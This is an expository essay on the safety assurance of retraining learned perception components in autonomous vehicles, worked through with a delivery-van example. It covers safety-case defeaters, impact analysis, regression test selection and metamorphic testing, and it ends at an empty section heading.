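# Software changes in autonomous systems that cannot be fully specified: what impact analysis and extra testing can show

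## The problem and the proposed remedy

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones run on software that their makers keep changing after release. Many changes are easy to describe beforehand. If an engineer lowers a vehicle's top speed from 50 to 40 km/h, a reviewer can work out what will differ on the road and check it. Other changes, such as retraining a neural network, are harder to describe because developers can state what they hope to improve but cannot list what else the vehicle may do differently. In 2021 a group of British safety engineers included this problem in a set of model safety arguments. They briefly proposed analysing the impact and risk of the change, testing more, and deploying the result in limited capacity at first.

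### An example vehicle

One example is a driverless van that delivers parcels in one city. Its camera feeds a detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a label ("pedestrian", "cone", "car") and a confidence score. A tracker discards boxes that score below 0.5 and links the rest from frame to frame to produce a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner uses that list to choose the van's path and speed. An emergency-braking guard, a separate safety monitor with its own radar, overrides the planner and brakes hard when the radar detects an obstacle less than 1.5 seconds ahead. The engineers chose 1.5 seconds after trials in which the planner had nearly always begun to brake earlier than that.

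The detector is a learned component. It was trained on labelled pictures, and no engineer wrote the rules by which it tells a cone from a child in an orange coat. Engineers wrote the tracker, planner and guard as ordinary code. The van's operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it has to work, is the streets of that city by day and night, at up to 50 km/h, without snow.

Suppose the van handles roadworks badly. It stops for minutes in front of a row of cones, and twice it has driven into a lane that workers had closed. The operator asks for a detector that "handles roadworks better". The developers collect pictures of roadworks, add them to the training data and retrain the network.

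A request to improve how an autonomous vehicle detects construction zones is realistic. *ROADWork* (2024) introduced a dataset of American work zones and showed that large pretrained vision models do poorly there, while purpose-built baselines recognise the objects much better. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that the robotaxi company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 because they could enter these zones and continue at speed. The planned fix includes software that detects the zones better.

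### What "handles roadworks better" does not specify

Even the word "roadworks" is imprecise. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026), from the Freie Universität Berlin, adapted the American images for use on German streets. Cones made up 68% of the objects in the adapted set, because a cone detector had pre-selected many of the frames. The Berlin group's own recordings of German roadworks contained only 89 cones, because German crews rarely use cones at roadworks. A detector could get much better at detecting American roadworks and hardly better at detecting German ones, and its developers could still claim to have done what the operator asked.

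The word "better" is also imprecise. Jacobs reports that Waymo's filing gave two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Retraining the detector can help with the first problem but not the second, which is in the planner's priorities.

The larger gap concerns everything that has nothing to do with roadworks. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the network, and the same weights serve every label. Several things could plausibly happen to the van:

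- At dusk the new detector labels the child in the orange coat as a cone.
- It still labels the child as a pedestrian, but with a score of 0.45 where the old detector gave 0.55. The tracker, whose code nobody touched, throws the box away.
- The boxes jitter slightly more from frame to frame, the tracker computes a speed for a parked car, and the planner brakes for it.
- Pedestrians appear on the tracker's list half a second later than before. The planner brakes later, the guard steps in more often, and the van stops hard with a lorry close behind.

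None of these has to happen, but an engineer who has only the request cannot tell whether any of them will. The engineer who lowered the top speed could have answered at once. The theoretical reasons for this difficulty are fairly fundamental, and ordinary commercial practice makes it worse. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, observed that suppliers may update learned components with effects unknown to the vehicle's developers.

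A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it, such as the hard stops in front of the lorry. Regression testing means running tests after a change to find regressions. If the developers run the old and new detectors on the same pictures, each picture that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Overall accuracy can improve despite negative flips. Out of 10,000 test pictures, the new detector might get 300 right that the old one got wrong, and 100 wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy would then rise by two percentage points, even if all 100 negative flips were pictures of pedestrians at dusk.

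Every test also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the outcome is correct. For a picture, the oracle can be a label that a person drew. For a drive past a trench with two workers beside it, somebody has to decide how slowly the vehicle must go, and reasonable people will disagree.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Before the van may drive, its makers have to persuade a regulator, or the person legally responsible for it, that it is safe enough. In many industries, makers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument is made up of claims, which are assertions about the system or one of its parts. The claim "The van is acceptably safe on these streets" is too vague for any single test to support, so the makers keep breaking it into narrower claims until each can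 be checked directly against evidence. One of them might be that the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the van to stop, with a test report on 50,000 labelled pictures as evidence.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes defeaters as doubts that reflect gaps in evidence and reasoning. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them into three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, such as two late stops for pedestrians in rain in the van's logs. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as careless labelling of the pictures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound. For example, if all 50,000 pictures date from summer, a good score on them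 does not establish how well the van will perform in winter.

The 2021 templates are based on the method set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which makes a systematic search for defeaters part of building the case. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete, and its top claim lacks support, until the team has either refuted every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

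Retraining the detector raises an undercutting defeater against every piece of evidence about it. The test report describes the old network, and although its figures may also hold for the new one, someone now has to justify that. Reviewers may also need to reopen defeaters they dismissed last year. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends that teams record the assumptions behind each dismissal so that reviewers can revisit it when the context changes. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that an update can also upset the calibration of a safety monitor. For example, the van's guard uses a 1.5-second figure based on how the planner behaved with the old detector.

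### The templates of 2021

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a research body of the UK Ministry of Defence. They had in mind an unmanned vehicle that carries equipment over fairly easy ground and a surveillance drone. They meant the templates to support an engineer's own reasoning, and warned against treating them as forms to fill in.

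One template deals with adaptation and change. It splits its top claim, that the deployed system will continue to be safe, into three subclaims, following an international standard on systems whose surroundings keep changing.

The agreed changes are adequate. The people with a stake in the van have settled what to change, and their description of the change is well-defined, complete and valid, as any safety requirement should be. A well-defined requirement is, among other things, unambiguous, verifiable, and traceable both to a part of the design and to individual test cases. Complete requirements cover every applicable safety issue, and meeting valid requirements reduces the risk to an acceptable level. The template calls for an impact assessment here because a modified learned component may need new protections in the guards.

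The argument claims that changes are implemented adequately and deployed correctly. For conventional code, such as the van's planner, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that ordinary engineering procedures suffice. They think learned components almost certainly need extra verification to show that the change has introduced no unintended behaviour. They also expect regression tests showing that a retrained algorithm performs at the same level as the old one. If "level" means an average, the case of the 100 pedestrians at dusk would pass these tests. The change may have to be deployed to a fleet in phases, so that vans with the old and new detectors share streets. The developers then have to make sure that the versions interact safely.

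The change infrastructure is adequate. The organisation has policies and procedures for change on several time scales, from an attack or component failure that needs an immediate response to new legislation that takes years. These procedures must themselves be open to change, and so must the procedures for changing them, but this regress is not taken further.

### The entry on changes that nobody can specify

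The operator's request fails the requirement that changes be well-defined. Bloomfield and colleagues list "Changes too complex to be specified adequately" among their defeaters for adaptation and change. This defeater challenges the well-defined part of the claim "Agreed changes adequate". The only mitigations listed for it are "Impact and risk analysis, increased testing to understand full impact of changes" and "Deploy in limited capacity to gain confidence following changes".

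Impact analysis means working out which parts, requirements, hazards, tests and evidence a change may affect. For the van, an analyst would start at the detector, follow its output to the tracker's 0.5 threshold, the planner and the guard's 1.5 seconds, and list the reports that describe the old network. Risk analysis means judging how likely and how severe the resulting harms are. Losing track of a pedestrian at dusk may be very rare but may kill someone, while a needless stop for a parked car may happen daily and mostly annoy people. Limited deployment means releasing a change to a few systems, or under restricted conditions, before wider use. The operator might put the new detector into five of its 200 vans, in daylight, on slow streets.

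Analysis and testing happen before the public is exposed to the change, whereas limited deployment produces evidence by exposing some people to whatever risk remains. Elsewhere in the templates, in discussing the early operation of novel systems, Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the makers would have to argue that a period of increased risk is acceptable, and would probably need some quantitative modelling to do it.

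Two neighbouring entries in the table are relevant to how much the remedy can achieve. The first is that it may be difficult to trace a change in a learned component to particular requirements. An engineer can point to the line of code that holds the tracker's threshold, but can tie the requirement "find pedestrians at dusk" only to the whole network or to a broad set of training pictures. The suggested way to compensate is more testing, including regression tests to check that performance has not diminished. The second entry is that simulation test cases are difficult to define for a modified learned component. The suggestion here is to use impact analysis to go through the original test specification and pick out candidate tests, and then to test more.

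The entries depend on one another. Extra testing substitutes for the missing specification, and impact analysis helps to choose the tests. But impact analysis works by tracing connections, which the table lists as doubtful for learned components, and the proposed remedy is more testing. Partial tracing and partial testing can still improve each other, but neither provides an independent account of what the retrained detector should do.

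The paper seems to acknowledge this. In its worked diagram of how the defeaters evolve as evidence comes in, the doubt about changes to conventional components goes away, but the doubt about re-verifying the learned component remains because the evidence may not be enough to rebut it. The paper's closing advice also calls for proposed changes to be fully understood, well-defined and detailed enough for qualified people to decide on. Nobody can describe a change to the van's detector that fully, so the remedies serve as a fallback, and the templates give no measure of how much analysis or testing would make up for the missing description.

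Refusing every change of this kind would not be safe either. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that not updating may be riskier, for example when a critical flaw has been found or the operating environment has changed, and they want both options investigated. Without the new detector, the van still drives into closed lanes. An operator can sometimes restrict how the old software is used while it develops the new version. Jacobs reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the affected situations while it worked on its fix.

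Later guidance gives much the same advice. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the driving system of the British company Wayve and included change impact analysis for updates in the field. Wayve's system is end-to-end, meaning that learning covers the whole path from sensors to driving, so an analyst has fewer hand-written interfaces along which to trace a change than in the example van. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for impact analysis of every safety-relevant change, with targeted regression tests for minor changes and perhaps a new evaluation of the system when core behaviour changes. It adds that a better average benchmark score does not justify release. This advice is sensible, but the van's developers do not know beforehand whether retraining its detector counts as a minor change.

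The table pairs each doubt with possible mitigations and draws on two expert workshops held in the summer of 2020, one about requirements and one about sensors, guards and monitors. The paper reports that the templates had been well received by a wide audience, that validation was still under way, and that the planned next step was to apply them to a specific autonomous vehicle. The table does not report any trial in which engineers applied the mitigations to a changed system and counted the regressions they caught and missed, so it does not show whether impact analysis, more testing and a limited release would find the case of the child in the orange coat.

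## Theoretical reasons why a change may resist full description

The operator's request for a detector that "handles roadworks better" leaves a gap in intent, because nobody has stated what the van should do at every kind of roadworks. It also leaves a gap in effect, because nobody knows what else the van will do differently after retraining. The two gaps often occur together, but a change can have either one alone.

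Suppose the engineers lower the tracker's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The tracker will then keep boxes that score at least 0.4 but less than 0.5, which it used to discard. The engineers can describe this immediate effect exactly, but whether it is desirable is less clear, because some of those boxes are pedestrians and others are shadows, and nobody has settled how many needless stops are acceptable for each extra pedestrian detected. Suppose instead that the operator asks for a detector that finds 95% of the cones in a fixed set of labelled pictures. This intent is precise and anyone can check the result, but a network that meets the target may stop detecting children in orange coats.

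Impact analysis and testing address the effect gap. They help with the intent gap only when someone can recognise a wrong outcome on seeing it. Suppose a test drive shows that the van now passes a trench with two workers at 25 km/h, where it used to pass at 15. If a site safety officer watches the recording and says 25 is too fast, the developers learn something about the intended behaviour that nobody had written down. If the reviewers cannot agree, the developers have documented the difference but still don't know whether it is acceptable, and more test drives past trenches will not settle the question.

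### Concepts that nobody can write down

Engineers often use a learned component because they could not write a specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles applies to such components. Engineers who follow the standard refine requirements into a design and then into code, then check each stage against what they wrote. This only works if each component is fully specified. A training set cannot replace that specification, because it is necessarily incomplete. Salay and colleagues also found that about 40% of the standard's techniques for single components do not apply to learned ones at all.

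They also suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify even in principle, since there is evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that people need examples as well. They recommend asking for partial specifications where possible, instead of requiring complete ones or excluding such functions from vehicles. For example, if a specification says that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall (about 2.7 metres), software can reject any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection.

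Rules of this kind can expose false detections, but not missed people. In the van, that rule would remove the detection of a four-metre figure on a billboard. It would not catch the child whom the detector labels as a cone, because it applies only to boxes already labelled "pedestrian".

Engineers can still describe such a change at some levels. Salay and colleagues point out that engineers can completely state the high-level requirement "identify pedestrians", trace it to a hazard, and write careful requirements for the data. The van's developers can list every roadworks picture they added and store every weight from before and after retraining. They then have a complete record of what they changed but still no description of what the van will do.

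The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) takes much the same position eight years later. The report notes that it is unclear how one would specify that an image contains a car. The training examples serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety therefore depends on the assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This assumption gives little guidance on a small upright figure in orange, which lies somewhere between the pedestrians and the cones. Mathematical proof offers only limited help because existing methods certify narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in the pixels, and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore falls back on testing.

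The report proposes ways to narrow the intent gap. Developers can divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and set stricter error targets where mistakes would do more harm. Several teams can also write the requirements independently, and good agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid. This would take little effort for the van. If one team writes that the van should pass an open trench at 10 km/h and another writes 30 km/h, the operator has found a gap in intent before training begins.

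Agreement between two teams does not guarantee a complete description, since both can overlook the same situation. The National Academies also warn that developers cannot check before deployment whether their data cover every important way the world varies. Vehicles on public roads will keep encountering new situations, so their makers will have to keep collecting data and retraining. Changes that cannot be fully specified are therefore a routine part of running such a system.

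### Testing without a known right answer

The intent gap reappears in testing as the test oracle problem. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) states that testers of learned systems usually lack a reliable oracle and do not know the desired outcome beforehand. Metamorphic testing is a partial workaround, in which the tester specifies how the outputs for two related inputs should compare instead of the correct output for each.

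For the van, a tester might take a noon picture of a child in an orange coat and darken it by computer until it resembles dusk. Let s(x) be the detector's "pedestrian" score for the child in picture x, and let d(x) be the darkened picture. The relation is:

if s(x) ≥ 0.5, then s(d(x)) ≥ 0.5.

If the tracker keeps the child at noon, it should keep the child at dusk. Suppose the old detector scores the child 0.81 in a picture taken at noon and 0.55 in a darkened copy, which satisfies this relation. The new detector scores 0.83 and 0.45, which violates it. The tester has found the regression without collecting or labelling any pictures taken at dusk.

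The same idea works for driving decisions. Adding a second worker beside the trench should never make the van go faster. If the van passes one worker at 25 km/h and two at 27, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the right speed.

The method has limits. A van that passes one worker at 40 km/h and two at 38 satisfies the relation, but 38 may still be far too fast. A detector that misses the child at noon passes the darkening test, because the relation applies only when the detector finds the child at noon. The relation can also be wrong. If the second worker is waving traffic through, the van may be right to speed up. Chandrasekaran and colleagues caution that a system which satisfies every relation can still contain faults, and that good relations require strong knowledge of the domain. But they also cite a case in which testers combined metamorphic testing with random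 inputs and found critical errors in the obstacle-perception module of a driving system.

Differential testing is another way to test without an oracle. Testers run several implementations of the same function and investigate wherever they disagree. The van's developers already have a second implementation, the old detector. But they retrained the network to change some of its answers, so disagreement at roadworks may be an improvement, while disagreement elsewhere is suspicious. Somebody then has to decide whether a street market fenced off with cones counts as roadworks. The comparison also won't reveal mistakes that both detectors make.

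### Predicting the effects of a change to written code

Even when the intent of a change is clear, there is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can predict its effects. This limit applies to ordinary code that involves no machine learning.

No tool can always decide whether two versions of a program give the same output for every input, which makes the problem undecidable. Suppose the old version accepts a whole number n and always returns 0. The new version runs some program P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it has not. The two versions differ for some n exactly when P eventually finishes. A tool that could always compare two versions could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) bases the same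 conclusion on a more general theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.

Strictly, the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. The van's computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could test every input. But a colour picture of one million pixels at 24 bits each can take 2^24,000,000 different values, which is too many to test in practice.

A general-purpose analysis that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, either reporting differences that do not exist or missing some that do. If an analysis instead gives no answer in some cases, a careful reviewer has to treat the code in those cases as possibly affected.

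Existing tools make all of these compromises, even on small programs. Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023), in *PASDA*, tested a comparison tool on 141 pairs of Java programs. The tool classified 61% to 74% of the pairs correctly, with time limits from ten seconds to an hour. The best of three earlier tools reached 67%. Such tools follow every path through a program and pass the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. They fail on loops without a fixed number of repetitions, because the list of paths never ends, and on functions such as the tangent, which solvers do not fully model. A program that plans a vehicle's path is likely to contain both.

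Charalambous and colleagues show that a tool can give more answers but also raise more false alarms. Their basic check reached a verdict on only 70 of 272 pairs of C programs. It never declared two different programs the same. It raised 14 alarms about pairs that the benchmark listed as equivalent, though the team traced nine such alarms to errors in the benchmark's labels. They then had language models write contracts, short statements of what the old code guarantees to the code that calls it, and had a verifier check each contract against the old code. This raised the number of verdicts to between 102 and 106. With Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models, the contracts added 35 verdicts, of which 9 were correct and 26 were false alarms. For a safety reviewer, false alarms are better than missed differences, but someone has to investigate them.

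Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every pair of programs, but engineers can still predict the effects of many real changes easily. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, calculate how many inputs a security fix affects. They express the versions before and after the fix as formulas that link inputs to outputs, then repeatedly halve the range of inputs until a solver can show that the versions agree on every input in a piece, or disagree on every one. One fix to the Linux kernel changed the outcome for 56 of the 2^32 possible values of a variable, those from 8 to 63. Another affected 87.5% of the possible values, and a fix to the video software FFmpeg affected only the value zero.

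Sarker and colleagues suggest that maintainers should examine fixes more closely when they affect more of the range of possible inputs. This is a reasonable way to sort fixes at first, but it does not measure how often a vehicle will meet the affected inputs or how much harm could result. For example, a variable that counts the people in front of a van has billions of possible values, but a change that affects only the value 1 would matter every day.

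### Does changing anything change everything?

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, gives the best-known argument that learned components are worse in this respect. It calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs together, so if the typical values of one input change, or an input is added or removed, training may alter the weight that the model gives to all the others. The paper extends the principle to training settings and to the selection of data, which the van's developers changed when they added pictures of roadworks.

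A toy version of the detector shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has found an upright object and has to decide between "cone" and "pedestrian". It computes one internal quantity, h, from how orange the object is (between 0 and 1) and whether it is conical (0 or 1):

h = a × orange + 0.3 × conical

cone score = h − 0.5

pedestrian score = 0.9 − 0.5 × h

The old network has a = 0.7. It loses a dirty cone whose orange value is 0.8, so the developers retrain it on more roadworks, and a rises to 0.9.

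| Object | Correct label | Old score for that label | New score for that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty cone | cone | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Child in an orange coat | pedestrian | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Child in a blue coat | pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the tracker's threshold at 0.5, the van now detects the cone but no longer detects the child in orange. The cone and pedestrian scores both use h, so raising a to detect cones also affects how pedestrians are scored. The change does not affect every pedestrian, however, since the child in blue is exactly as visible as before. A real network has millions of weights, and retraining can adjust all of them. If the training pictures include enough children in orange coats at dusk, retraining will also tend to correct the missed detection.

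The argument therefore does not fully support the slogan. Sculley and colleagues argue from experience with live systems that the other weights "may all change", but they do not measure how far outputs moved. Shared weights make wide effects possible, but that does not show that the effects are large, let alone dangerous. Salay and colleagues add that training can settle on different solutions even from identical data, and that two solutions may differ greatly in structure yet behave similarly. Developers who find that every weight has changed have therefore learned almost nothing about the van's behaviour. The size of the side effects has to be measured, and experimenters have approached this by running old and new models on the same inputs.

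The stronger part of the Google argument concerns the surrounding system. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. For example, the van's operator might have a scheduling program that reads the detector's pedestrian counts to avoid crowded streets. An impact analyst who works from the design documents will not find this program. Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. If the old detector drew its boxes slightly too low, a developer may have trained a small second model to shift them up. Once the detector is retrained to draw the boxes correctly, the second model will shift them too high.

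They also warn that improving one model can make a combination of models worse. Suppose the van's old detector misses 1 obstacle in 100, the guard's radar also misses 1 in 100, and the misses are independent. Both then miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. The new detector misses only 1 in 200, but the radar now also misses one in ten of those obstacles, so both fail 1 time in 2,000. The van is five times as likely to miss an obstacle altogether, even though a test of the detector alone would show that it misses half as many as before.

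Sculley and colleagues suggest using separate models where a problem divides naturally, and measuring performance on individual slices of the data, such as dusk, rain or children. Measuring by slice would have caught the regression in the toy example if someone had thought to define a slice for orange coats.

### Making a change small enough to describe

All of this assumes that the developers retrain the whole detector and let the effects spread. They have some choice about both, and a well-designed system can make it possible to specify a change that otherwise could not be specified.

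A narrow interface is one way to limit the effects of a change. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that shrinks a box by a fixed margin. The old version fails to reduce the height, and the new version corrects this. But the only code that calls the function reads just the width, so the change does not affect it. The van's tracker similarly receives only labels, positions and scores. If a pedestrian's score moves from 0.90 to 0.80, still above the threshold, and nothing else about the box changes, the tracker's list stays the same as long as no other part of the van reads the score. Developers can then require that, on a fixed set of recorded drives without roadworks, the new list match the old one to within 20 centimetres and a tenth of a second. They could not have written such a requirement for the network's weights. The requirement uses the old behaviour as the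 standard, so it does not need to define "pedestrian", but it also preserves the old mistakes and covers only the recorded drives.

Architecture determines how many such interfaces exist. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that the standard permit learning only inside individual components, with written code connecting them. They objected to end-to-end driving systems because any internal structure that emerges from training can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. Wayve did not follow this advice, and engineers have since applied a safety case to its end-to-end system. Even an end-to-end system has an interface at its outputs, where a guard can limit speed and steering.

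Developers can also make the change smaller. They could leave the old detector as it is and add a second network that detects only roadworks and is allowed only to lower the van's speed or close a lane to the planner. If the extra network does not delay the old one, the list of pedestrians stays the same. Engineers can specify the limits of the new network's effect on the van, even though nobody can fully specify what it will recognise as roadworks. This resembles the "safety envelope" that Salay and colleagues describe, in which a learned component may choose only among behaviours already known to be safe. Some regulators apply a related idea by approving a range of changes in advance.

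The argument for small changes is strong, but even a change that only makes a van more cautious can cause harm, because a van that slows down more often may get hit from behind. Additions also accumulate. After five of them, the system may be close to the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues warn about, where improving any one part can make the whole worse.

The restriction also solves only part of the operator's problem. A network that can only add caution could keep the van out of closed lanes, but it could not prevent the long stops in front of cones. To avoid those stops, the van has to drive on where it used to wait, and somebody has to decide when that is safe.

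## Impact analysis and studies of engineers who use it

The van's developers have to work out what a new detector could affect before they put it on the road. Engineers who maintain safety-critical software do this routinely. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, quote a rule from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Under this rule, when a modification changes earlier work, an impact analysis must determine which software modules it affects and which safety activities the team has to repeat. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) point out in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* that the standards give little guidance on how to do the analysis.

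### Tracing a change through the van

The procedure is easiest to follow on a change to written code. Suppose the planner contains these lines, which set the speed when there is an obstacle ahead:

```
1  gap = distance_to(obstacle)
2  limit = speed_limit(map, position)
3  margin = 1.5
4  if obstacle.label == "cone": margin = 0.5
5  speed = min(limit, safe_speed(gap - margin))
6  indicator = turn_signal(route)
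```

The van plans to stop 1.5 metres short of most obstacles but only 0.5 metres short of a cone. Some vans have been nudging cones, so the engineers want to raise the 0.5 in line 4 to 0.8. Identifying the change takes them a minute because it is only one number.

Next they trace what depends on that number. A call graph shows which functions call which others, and a data-flow graph shows which values the program computes from which. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced around 1980, uses such graphs to extract the statements relevant to one point in a program. A forward slice contains everything that a given statement can influence. The forward slice from line 4 includes line 5 and whatever uses the speed, such as the motor controller. Line 6 is outside the slice, so nobody has to recheck the turn signal.

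Slices cover only code. To find what else a change affects, engineers follow traceability links, which are records that tie a requirement to the code that implements it, the hazards it controls and the tests that check it. Here the links might lead to the requirement "stop before any obstacle", the hazard of hitting a road worker, and a report on stopping-distance tests that someone now has to repeat or show are still valid. The engineers also ask colleagues, who may know of effects that the links don't record. One of them may remember that cones mark the depot's narrow gate, where a van that stops 30 centimetres earlier will block the entrance.

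The engineers then judge the risk. Stopping slightly earlier should not make the van more likely to hit anyone, and a blocked gate is a nuisance. Finally, they choose tests, mainly recorded drives that include cones.

Suppose the engineers apply the same procedure to the retrained detector. The obstacle in line 1 and its label in line 4 both come from the detector through the tracker. The slice therefore contains lines 1, 4 and 5, everything that uses the speed, and most of the rest of the van's driving software. The links lead from there to nearly every hazard and nearly every test, which is correct but which the engineers knew before they started.

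The trace stops being informative at the detector's output. A dependency graph records that a value can change, but not how or for which images. An engineer who follows it learns that the planner relies on the label "pedestrian", but not whether the detector will now label children in orange coats at dusk differently. Tracing further back into the network does not help, because the network uses the same weights for every label.

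The trace is still worth doing because it leads to items that a developer might forget, such as the tracker's 0.5 threshold and the 1.5 seconds in the guard. It also justifies leaving the door locks and turn signals alone. But it cannot support the risk judgement, because it does not show how often a failure would happen. Suppose 200 vans each pass 400 pedestrians a day, which makes 80,000 encounters. If the new detector loses one pedestrian in a million encounters, the fleet loses one about every 12 days. At one in 100 million, the fleet loses one about every three and a half years. The impact analysis would contain the same entry, "may lose track of a pedestrian", in both cases.

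### Safe selection of regression tests

Test selection is the step where researchers have come closest to a guarantee. In the 1990s Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold developed a method of "safe" regression test selection, meaning that it leaves out no existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version.

The tester first runs the old program on every test and records which branches of the code each test takes. A tool then compares the old and new versions, following the order in which their statements can execute. Where a branch leads to different statements in the two versions, the tool selects every test that took that branch. Suppose the planner has 1,000 recorded drives as tests, and the van has to react to a cone in 120 of them. Only those 120 execute the changed half of line 4, so the tool leaves out the other 880.

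A test that never reaches changed code executes the same statements as before, so it must give the same result. Selecting only the tests whose results will differ would be better, but that problem is undecidable. The method therefore also selects some tests whose results will not change. In many of the 120 drives, the speed limit rather than the cone will determine the van's speed, so the result will stay the same.

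The guarantee holds only if the old program passed its tests and the expected results are still right. A test that requires the van to stop 0.5 metres from a cone is now obsolete, so somebody has to find and correct it. Everything except the code must also stay the same between the two runs, including the hardware, the timing and any stored data. The guarantee covers only existing tests, and the method cannot create a test with a worker standing among cones if no recorded drive contains one.

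The method fails on a retrained detector in one of two ways, depending on how the tool treats the weights. If the tool counts them as part of the program, every test that contains a camera picture executes the changed part, so the tool selects all of those tests. This is safe but saves almost no testing. If the weights sit in a separate data file and the tool compares only code, it finds no difference and selects no tests. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the change in stored data violates one of its assumptions, but a developer who trusted the tool would release the detector untested.

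Engineers can repeat every test, but this may check less than it seems to. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined the test code of 11 open-source machine-learning projects. They found tests for 17 properties, such as correctness, consistency and efficiency, but the projects tested only 20% to 30% of these properties frequently. The makers of a certified vehicle may well test more broadly than volunteers do.

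Openja and colleagues also describe how randomness and rounding make a learned system's results vary from run to run, so testers often accept any value close to the expected one. Suppose a test for the van expects a pedestrian score of 0.502 and tolerates differences below 0.005. A new score of 0.498 passes, although the tracker will now discard the pedestrian. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing tests when developers replace a whole learned module.

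### How a change spreads through a safety case

The developers also have to repair the safety case. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid set out rules for tracing a change through a safety case. They drew on the literature and on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to follow the knock-on effects of a change through long written documents. Often nobody had recorded the assumptions behind a claim, and the engineers had to investigate to find out what a change affected.

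Their method requires a safety case drawn as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Context, such as an assumption or an operating limit, appears beside the claim that relies on it. In the damage phase, engineers mark whatever a change puts in doubt. In the recovery phase, they repair the argument from the top down. A repair can cause damage elsewhere, so they may have to repeat both phases.

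Two rules determine what a change casts doubt on. A change to a claim or a piece of evidence casts doubt on its links to the claims above it, the items below it and its context. A change to context casts doubt on the claim it belongs to and everything beneath that claim, because the lower claims inherit the context. The rules are deliberately pessimistic. They cover every possible effect, and a safety engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to write down why they judged an item unaffected.

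Kelly and McDermid illustrate this with the control system of a nuclear reactor, which has to respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, the analysis can no longer support the 2.7-second claim, but the test results still support the 5-second claim. The engineer could accept the weaker argument, put off repairing it, or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool, which Kelly and McDermid think is probably the most effective choice. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would need to restate only the 2.7-second claim.

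This example has both features that they recommend building into a safety case. One is a safety margin, which they compare to a car's crumple zone. The other is diverse evidence, so that a claim can still hold if one piece of evidence for it is lost.

Both features are less reliable for the van. Suppose its safety case requires the detector to find pedestrians at least 30 metres ahead, and the average distance in testing has fallen from 41 metres to 36. The margin appears to have absorbed the change, but an average of 36 metres can include a child in an orange coat whom the detector finds only at 12 metres.

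The guard is the van's diverse evidence, but its 1.5-second setting reflects the planner's behaviour with the old detector, so the evidence for the guard depends in part on the evidence for the detector. Kelly and McDermid list this kind of dependency among the limitations of their method, because the diagram does not record links between pieces of evidence and engineers have to find them separately. If they overlook this one, they will mark the detector's evidence as damaged but not the guard's, and the safety case will look stronger than it is.

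Kelly and McDermid built the rules into a software tool and report that anything beyond a trivial example needs such a tool. The reactor example shows how the rules work but does not measure how many real effects engineers find with them.

### What engineers do in practice

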